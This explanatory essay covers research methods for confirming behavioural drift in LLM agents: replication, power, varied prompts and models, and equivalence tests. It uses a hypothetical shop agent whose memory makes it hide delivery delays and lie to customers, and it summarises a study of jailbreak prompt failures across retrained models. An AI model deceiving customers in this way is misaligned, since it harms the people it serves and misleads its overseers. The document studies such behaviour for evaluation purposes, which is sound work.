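Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, with p-values of 0.0021 and 0.00042. However, the number of pairs on which the two conditions disagreed fell from 38 to 32 in the first comparison and from 36 to 24 in the second, so at least 6 and 12 pairs, respectively, showed a disagreement only in the first stage. The net differences were identical partly by luck, since chance could easily have moved either one by five pairs.

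The results from the fresh seeds thus support a claim about the average over these 290 pairs, but they don't establish that showing the failed program harms any particular pair. Likewise, if honesty in the invented shop falls more with memory on in both batches, the researchers can report an average effect, but they can't assume that the customers who heard lies in the first batch would hear them again.

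If the true effects were as large as in the first stage, İşcan's two tests had a 72% and an 83% chance of succeeding. If the effects were half as large, the chance fell to between 16% and 38%. İşcan therefore decided in advance that a non-significant result in the expected direction would count as "failed to confirm", not "refuted". The dates for this plan come from the project's own version history, not an outside registry.

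A third comparison, between real test cases and general advice, tested whether the content of the test cases mattered or whether any extra text would do. The real test cases came out ahead by 15 pairs. When İşcan repeated the comparison on 60 pairs from outside the original sample, the general advice came out ahead. That sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it is a reason to doubt that the advantage of real test cases extends to other tasks.

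The practical benefit of feedback was also smaller than it appears from the comparisons. Starting fresh and showing the failed program with test cases each solved 26 of the 290 pairs, while showing the failed program alone solved 8. In this sample, adding test cases only made up for the harm of showing the failed program, though İşcan doesn't claim that the two better methods are equally good in general.

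### An agent whose instructions were restored

*Layered Mutability* comes closest to a study of drift in an agent's behaviour. It tests whether an agent returns to its earlier behaviour when someone undoes a change to its self-description, a text that tells the agent what kind of character it has. In the first experiment, the self-description initially told an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and open about uncertainty. The experimenter changed it to favour quick, decisive answers. Simulated users then asked for speed and few caveats while the agent built up its memory. The experimenter then restored the original self-description but kept the memory.

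A model judge scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems from 1 to 7 for how decisive and free of caveats they were. The average was 2.0 for an agent with the original description and no memory, 7.0 with the new description and memory, and 5.4 after the description was back to normal. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained. The agent may just have been following a saved request, because one user had asked it to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. The experiment had no control arm in which an agent kept the original description throughout and received the same requests, so it can't show how much of the 0.68 those requests explain.

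The May 2026 version of the paper repeats this experiment and adds a pilot with a registered threshold. The pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten new problems and three seeds, for a total of 240 answers. Instead of a judge's scores, it measured how far each answer was from the one the unchanged agent gave to the same problem with the same seed. One measure counted the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the other compared their meanings with an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers. The ratio for each problem and seed was

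*H* = distance after restoring the description / distance with the new description and memory

To pass, the pilot needed a 95% confidence interval for the average *H* that was entirely above 0.30 in both models on at least one measure. It passed on both measures. On the meaning-based measure, the averages were 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the ten answers from one seed may resemble each other, the paper also gives wider intervals that allow for this. Their lower ends were 0.68 and 0.71, still far above 0.30. However, three seeds allow only a rough estimate of how much answers from the same seed resemble each other.

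The pilot passed, but it doesn't confirm the first result. It changed the models, problems, descriptions, memory and measure, so 0.78 and 0.68 estimate different quantities. The threshold was also easy to pass for reasons unrelated to drift. A distance can't be negative, and almost any change to the prompt will produce a somewhat different answer. If every change moved the answers by about the same distance, *H* would be close to 1 even if the agent kept nothing from the period with the new description.

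The measured distances fit that explanation. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance in meaning was 0.153 with the new description alone and 0.149 after the experimenter restored the old description but left the memory in place. According to the paper, the pilot can't distinguish a lasting effect of the change from a general reaction to extra text.

The pilot's memory makes a lasting effect even harder to detect. It consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the ten problems. The restored agent therefore received the same input as an agent that had the same 50 notes but had never had the new description, so nothing could carry over from the earlier period. The short notes may also encourage short answers, since GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters without them and 575 with them under the original description.

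The pilot also shows why researchers should test the program that applies their decision rule. The written rule required both models to pass, but the program required only one passing result from either model. The experimenter corrected the program 42 seconds after saving the verdict. Every result was above the threshold, so the mistake didn't affect the verdict, but it would have if only one model had passed.

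The paper describes a larger planned study with 2,700 answers, including a condition with neutral filler text of the same length as the notes, which would show whether the content of the notes matters or only their length. Testing whether the new description has a lasting effect would also require the agent to write its own notes under that description. The experimenter could then restore the original description and compare the agent with one that wrote its notes under the original description throughout.

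## What does a confirmed or failed result establish?

A confirmed result establishes that a shift recurs under the conditions shared by the exploratory and holdout runs. How far the result generalizes depends on what the researchers changed between the two batches. A failed result may mean that the shift never existed, but it can also come from too few runs, a changed model or a faulty measure.

### Claims and the evidence they need

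Suppose the holdout runs of the invented shop confirm that honesty falls more with memory on. The researchers might then want to make any of these claims:

| Claim about the fall in honesty | What has to be new | One observation is |
|---|---|---|
| It was not luck in the exploratory runs | The random seeds | One run |
| It happens with other tasks and prompts | The customers, complaints and instructions | One task or prompt |
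| It happens if the developer trains the same model again | The training run | One trained model |
| It happens in other models | The model | One model |
| It happens in real use | The whole setting, including users and memory | One deployment |

Each claim has its own sample size. A holdout batch with 84 runs per arm gives plenty of evidence for the first claim but only one observation for the third, because every run used the same trained model. If researchers choose *m* prompts, models or deployments at random and find the fall in every one, the share of the whole population that shows the fall could still be as low as 0.05^(1/*m*) at the 95% confidence level. That lower limit is 37% for three, 55% for five and 74% for ten.

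Evidence for a claim lower in the table doesn't automatically support the claims above it. Researchers who test ten models with one prompt may have found a result that holds only for that prompt.

### What fresh seeds leave unchanged

The difference between the arms in any batch has three parts:

measured difference = true difference + bias + chance variation

New seeds change only the chance variation between runs, so they don't remove bias in the measurement. Suppose memory has no effect on honesty, but the model judge marks agents down for mentioning their notes, which creates a bias of 0.5 standard deviations. A holdout stage with 84 runs per arm will confirm this false drift 80% of the time, as often as it would confirm a real shift of that size. Doubling the number of runs raises this to 99%.

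A leading prompt causes a different problem. Suppose the owner's instructions tell the agent to use everything it has learned to protect the shop's margins. An agent with 100 sessions of notes has more to use, and it may start to hide delivery delays. The fall in honesty is real, but it might disappear if the owner removed that instruction. If so, the researchers would be wrong to conclude that memory makes agents less honest in general.

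In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe an error that survived replication. An automated search over scaffolds for a small language model that answers questions about ageing found one that seemed much better than the original. The gain reappeared on a second set of questions. An audit later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question, as if the model had already given it. Replication couldn't reveal this because every call in both sets contained the answer. The gain came from questions to which the original scaffold had produced no readable answer. When the original was evaluated again, it produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions.

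Xu and Chen then introduced known faults into a working evaluation, one at a time, and measured how much each distorted the reported result in two separate samples. They counted a distortion as reproduced if it was larger than 5 percentage points in both samples, had the same direction, and differed by less than 5 points between them. The confidence intervals also had to meet these conditions. The distortion was reproduced in 9 of the 20 combinations of fault and model that they could evaluate. In 7 of the 9, its size followed largely from how they had built the fault, so the count is a poor guide to how often distortions would be reproduced elsewhere. In one of the more informative cases, a rule that changed the reference answer for about a fifth of the questions lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 9.7 points in the first sample and 9.0 in the second.

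The auditors found the original error by reading the inputs, comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the prompt should have contained, and comparing the model with trivial methods such as always giving the same answer. These simple checks need interpretation, because one of Xu and Chen's input checks flagged a problem in all seven of their fault-free evaluations.

### Other tasks and prompts

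Psychologists who study language usually sample both people and words, but for a long time many of their statistical tests treated only the people as a sample. Herbert Clark criticised this practice in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. If an experiment uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs, a difference between them may come from those particular words, and testing more people on the same words won't show whether it does. Clark proposed tests that treat both people and words as samples.

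The same problem arises in the shop if every run uses the same customer complaints. Suppose memory makes the agent less honest about some complaints and more honest about others, with no effect on average across all possible complaints. If the effect varies between complaints with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the measured difference is

2/*n* + τ²/*k*

where *n* is the number of runs per arm and *k* the number of complaints. More runs shrink only the first term. An ordinary test ignores the second, so it produces too many false findings about complaints in general. For τ = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.05/3, which should limit false findings to 1.7%, the actual rates are:

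| Complaints | False findings with 84 runs per arm | False findings with 840 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 70% |
| 10 | 13% | 55% |
| 40 | 4% | 27% |

Extra runs make the error more likely because they measure the effect of those particular complaints more precisely. The finding is true of the complaints in the experiment, and a second batch of runs with the same complaints will usually confirm it.

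Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one of the two samples produced false findings at least ten times as often as intended. But tests of the kind Clark proposed produced too few significant results when the items differed little or people responded alike.

The shop researchers can avoid the problem by drawing new complaints for every run from a large pool. Differences between complaints then add to the spread between runs, which the ordinary test already accounts for. The result applies to the pool, so if every complaint in it is about a late delivery, the result doesn't support claims about refunds.

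### Standardised mouse experiments

Biologists met a similar problem with laboratory conditions. They usually keep mice as alike as possible, with the same food, cages and handling. According to *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, they do this because uniform animals vary less within an experiment, so a test is more sensitive and needs fewer of them. But *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* points out that uniform conditions also make the results more specific to those conditions.

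Conditions are hard to match across laboratories. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* describes an attempt by Crabbe and colleagues to standardise behavioural tests across three laboratories. The animals left the same supplier on the same day, and the experimenters even wore the same kind of gloves, but the animals' behaviour still differed markedly between laboratories.

Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009) reports a study by Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Hanno Würbel that tested whether standardisation itself causes misleading results. They used existing data on three strains of mice from three laboratories, with two types of cage and three testing times. They treated each combination of laboratory, cage type and testing time as a separate experiment, 18 in all. Analysed separately, these experiments produced nearly ten times as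 many false differences between strains as expected by chance. When they regrouped the mice so that each group included mice from every environment, the number of false differences fell to the level expected by chance.

In the formula for complaints, a fully standardised experiment has *k* = 1. All its animals share one environment, so the test can't show whether a difference between strains is general or occurs only in that environment. The regrouping was a reanalysis, which Richter and colleagues called a proof of principle. Mixed groups also vary more, which makes both real and false differences harder to detect.

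### Deliberate variation in the shop

Holdout runs of an agent are easier to standardise than experiments on mice, because researchers can copy the shop exactly. If they want a result that holds in other shops, they should vary the products, opening stock, owner's instructions and customers. Every version of the shop should appear in both arms, so that differences between versions don't favour either arm.

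Suppose the average shift across all such versions is 0.5 standard deviations, and the shift varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers have 84 runs per arm and test the average of one difference per version. Their chance of confirming the shift depends on how they spread the runs:

| Versions of the shop | Runs per arm in each version | Chance of confirming the average shift |
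|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 16% |
| 12 | 7 | 52% |
| 84 | 1 | 76% |

All three designs use the same number of runs, but many versions with one run each are far better than a few versions with many runs each. A single version would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 in that shop, but no way to estimate how other shops differ.

Variation takes effort because someone has to create the versions and check that they work. Biologists have looked for easy ways to introduce it, and *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* proposes testing animals at different times instead of in different laboratories. The shop researchers could begin by varying what software can change automatically, such as the range of products and the wording of instructions. One standard shop is still reasonable for exploration because it makes odd behaviour easier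 to notice.

### Other training runs of the same model

A developer who trains a model twice on the same data gets two different models, because the initial values and the order of the data are usually random. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this randomness changes a model's behaviour. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, three trained on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

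Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request, 20 times. Chang and colleagues calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates across prompts between pairs of models. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
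|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| Also the original training run | 0.811 |
| Also the training data | 0.779 |

Most of the drop came from repeating the training, and new data added little to it. Reusing the same seed didn't help much. Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice from its original seed, and the correlation among the three resulting groups of models was only 0.844. Small numerical differences during training were apparently enough to produce a substantially different model.

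The training data accounted for 49% of the variance between models in the overall rate of non-refusal, the original training run for 32% and the safety training for 19%. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. Still, one model from each data collection was not enough to rank the collections reliably. When Chang and colleagues ranked two collections this way, they reversed the order given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

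These models were small and gave single answers, so the figures can't be applied to drift in agents. But the figures are a reason to expect a retrained model to differ in its details. If the shop agent lies about delivery dates but not about prices, a second model trained on the same data might do the reverse, even if both become less honest overall.

Most researchers can't repeat the training of a commercial model, so they should limit their claims to the version they tested. Developers can test several training runs before attributing drift to their data or training method. Other researchers can use open model families that include repeated training runs, as Chang and colleagues did.

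### Other models and real use

To claim that drift happens in language models generally, researchers need to test models from different developers, chosen before anyone sees their results. Five versions from one company probably share much of their data and training methods, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated models. Drift found in one model may well not appear in another, since Menon and colleagues found it in GPT-4o mini but hardly at all in newer models under the same pressure.

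A claim about real use needs evidence from several deployments. Arike et al. and Menon et al. used only simulations, so they don't provide it. Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, complain about different things or never notice a lie.

Each deployment also needs a control arm. A company could randomly assign its customers to two copies of the agent, one with persistent memory and one whose memory it wipes after every session. The researchers would calculate one difference per company. Even if honesty fell more with memory on in every company, a two-sided sign test would need at least seven companies to pass the 0.05/3 threshold, however many customers each company had. The companies must also be independent. If one supplier writes the instructions for all seven agents, a single bad sentence could cause the drift in all seven.

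### What caused the drift?

Because the experimenters decide which runs have memory, a confirmed difference shows that leaving the memory on changes the agent's measured behaviour, provided the measure is sound. It doesn't show which part of the memory matters.

Comparing runs can suggest a cause without establishing it. Suppose the agents that wrote "customers rarely check delivery dates" were also the least honest. The note might have made them lie, but a cash shortage might have led them both to write the note and to lie. Holdout runs would reproduce the correlation in either case. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by deleting the note from forks of those runs.

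Even a successful intervention may not fully explain the behavior. If deleting the note restores honesty, the note contributed to the lies, but any note about careless customers might have had the same effect. The researchers could check this by inserting differently worded notes with the same meaning.

### Drift beyond the tested length

A test that compares sessions 181–200 with the opening sessions gives no direct evidence about session 400. Researchers can fit a curve to the earlier sessions, but very different curves may fit equally well. Suppose honesty has fallen by 0.3 standard deviations at session 100 and by 0.5 at session 200. All of the following curves pass exactly through both points:

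| How the fall continues | Session 400 | Session 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It levels off towards a limit | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| It slows down but never levels off (a power law) | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| It continues at the rate between sessions 100 and 200 | 0.90 | 4.1 |

The forecasts for session 400 are close, so telling them apart would take a great many runs. By session 2,000 they differ by more than a factor of four. None of the curves allows for sudden changes. For example, the agent's notes might outgrow the space in its context at session 250, and the scaffold would then start to shorten them.

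The researchers can treat a forecast as a new hypothesis. They would record the predicted fall at session 400, with a margin of error, and then do longer runs. Until they do those runs, the confirmed claim covers only 200 sessions.

### Why a confirmation can fail

If the difference in the holdout runs isn't significant, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the researchers have to consider the other explanations first.

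| Explanation | Evidence for it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is wrong | A sound measure and an interval that excludes any fall large enough to matter | Report the hypothesis as refuted for this setup |
| There were too few runs | An interval that includes both no fall and a large one | Freeze a new plan with more runs |
| The model changed | Different version records, or a shift in the wiped arm between the two stages | Test the original version, if it is still available |
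| The measure is faulty | It misses a change that the researchers planted | Repair it on exploratory data, then carry out new holdout runs |

A failed test is almost uninformative if it has too few runs. Suppose the researchers think there is a 30% chance that their honesty lead is a real fall of 0.5 standard deviations and a 70% chance that it is nothing. After a failed test with 84 runs per arm, the chance that it is real drops to 8%. With 10 runs per arm, it drops only to 28%, because a test that small would probably fail even if the fall were real.

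Researchers can check whether a measure works by using a positive control, a case where they already know the effect is present. In the shop, they could instruct a few extra agents to start lying after session 100. If the judge detects no fall in honesty for these agents, its results for the others can't show whether their honesty fell. Obvious lies are easier to detect than evasive answers, so the planted change should be about as subtle as the one the hypothesis predicts.

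### Equivalence tests and verdict rules

A non-significant difference is not evidence that two arms are the same. To support a claim that they are, researchers use an equivalence test. They first set a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and conclude that the arms are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin in both directions.

Xu and Chen used such a rule in one of their studies to compare an optimised scaffold with a baseline that always gave the most common answer. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in each direction. If the whole interval for the difference in accuracy lay within the margin, the scaffold counted as no better or worse than the baseline. If the whole interval lay above or below the margin, the verdict was "above" or "below". Otherwise, it was "inconclusive".

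In the shop, a fall of 0.5 standard deviations would lead the owner to switch the memory off, so 0.5 can serve as the margin. With a threshold of 0.05/3, the matching confidence level is 98.3%. The researchers could fix these verdicts in the frozen plan:

| Example interval for the fall in honesty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.89 | Confirmed, but the fall may be smaller than the margin |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | Confirmed, but too small to matter |
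| −0.30 to 0.44 | Refuted, since the interval excludes a fall of 0.5 or more |
| −0.10 to 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| −0.89 to −0.15 | Refuted, with a change in the opposite direction |

The third verdict also meets the condition for equivalence, because the interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. With 84 runs per arm, the interval extends about 0.37 on either side of the estimate. If memory has no effect, the chance of establishing equivalence with that many runs is only about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 109 runs per arm. With 10 runs per arm, the interval is usually too wide to fit inside the margin. An interval as narrow as the one in the second row requires about 500 runs per arm.

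The researchers should apply these verdicts only after they have checked the experiment itself. The plan could require the following order:

1. If the judge misses the planted lies, the verdict is "measure failed".
2. If the model changed between the stages, the result applies to the new model, and the original hypothesis remains untested.
3. If too few runs finished, the verdict is "insufficient data".
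4. Otherwise, the interval decides.

Without a fixed order, researchers might accept a successful test at once and start looking for faults only when a test fails.

### A failed test and a retired test set

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) followed a rule of this kind and carefully investigated the failure afterwards. The study, which isn't about drift, tested whether a language model's internal activity contains information about an option the model rejects. Gemma 4 31B chose between two routes on small maps described in text. A probe, a small program trained on the model's internal activity, was then used to identify a place on the rejected route from six candidates. It succeeded only if it was right on both of two related maps, which would happen by chance about 2.8% of the time.

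Sion fixed three possible verdicts. The result would be "insufficient" if fewer than 180 pairs of maps or fewer than 100 families of related maps were usable. Otherwise, the hypothesis would be "met" if the probe clearly beat all four simpler methods and "not met" if it didn't. The probe succeeded only 3.0% of the time on the development data, but Sion still tested it unchanged on a sealed set of new maps.

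The test had 293 usable pairs from 200 families. The probe succeeded 2.0% of the time, while a method using only features of the text and the model's final choice succeeded 19.5%. Sion recorded the hypothesis as not met. The 95% interval put the probe between 12.9 and 22.0 points behind that method, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. Sion also declared the test set "consumed" and never used it to develop another probe.

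Further work on the development data showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even places named in the prompt, so its failure gave little information about rejected routes. An improved probe did much better, but each map had only two places at the relevant distance, one on each route, so it could have found the one on the chosen route and picked the other. A control that used this method succeeded on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the improved probe. Sion had prepared a confirmatory test of the improved probe but cancelled it, since even a success would not have supported the hypothesis.

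Sion then redesigned the maps to rule out this shortcut and added a positive control. The probe had to identify a place on the chosen route at least 80% of the time before its result on the rejected route would count. It first scored 39.9%, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer of the model, it reached 88.6%. It then identified the correct continuation of the rejected route 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

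This last result is exploratory, and Sion decided against a new confirmatory test. With about 600 families of maps, the test would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 2 percentage points, so a failure would have been hard to interpret.
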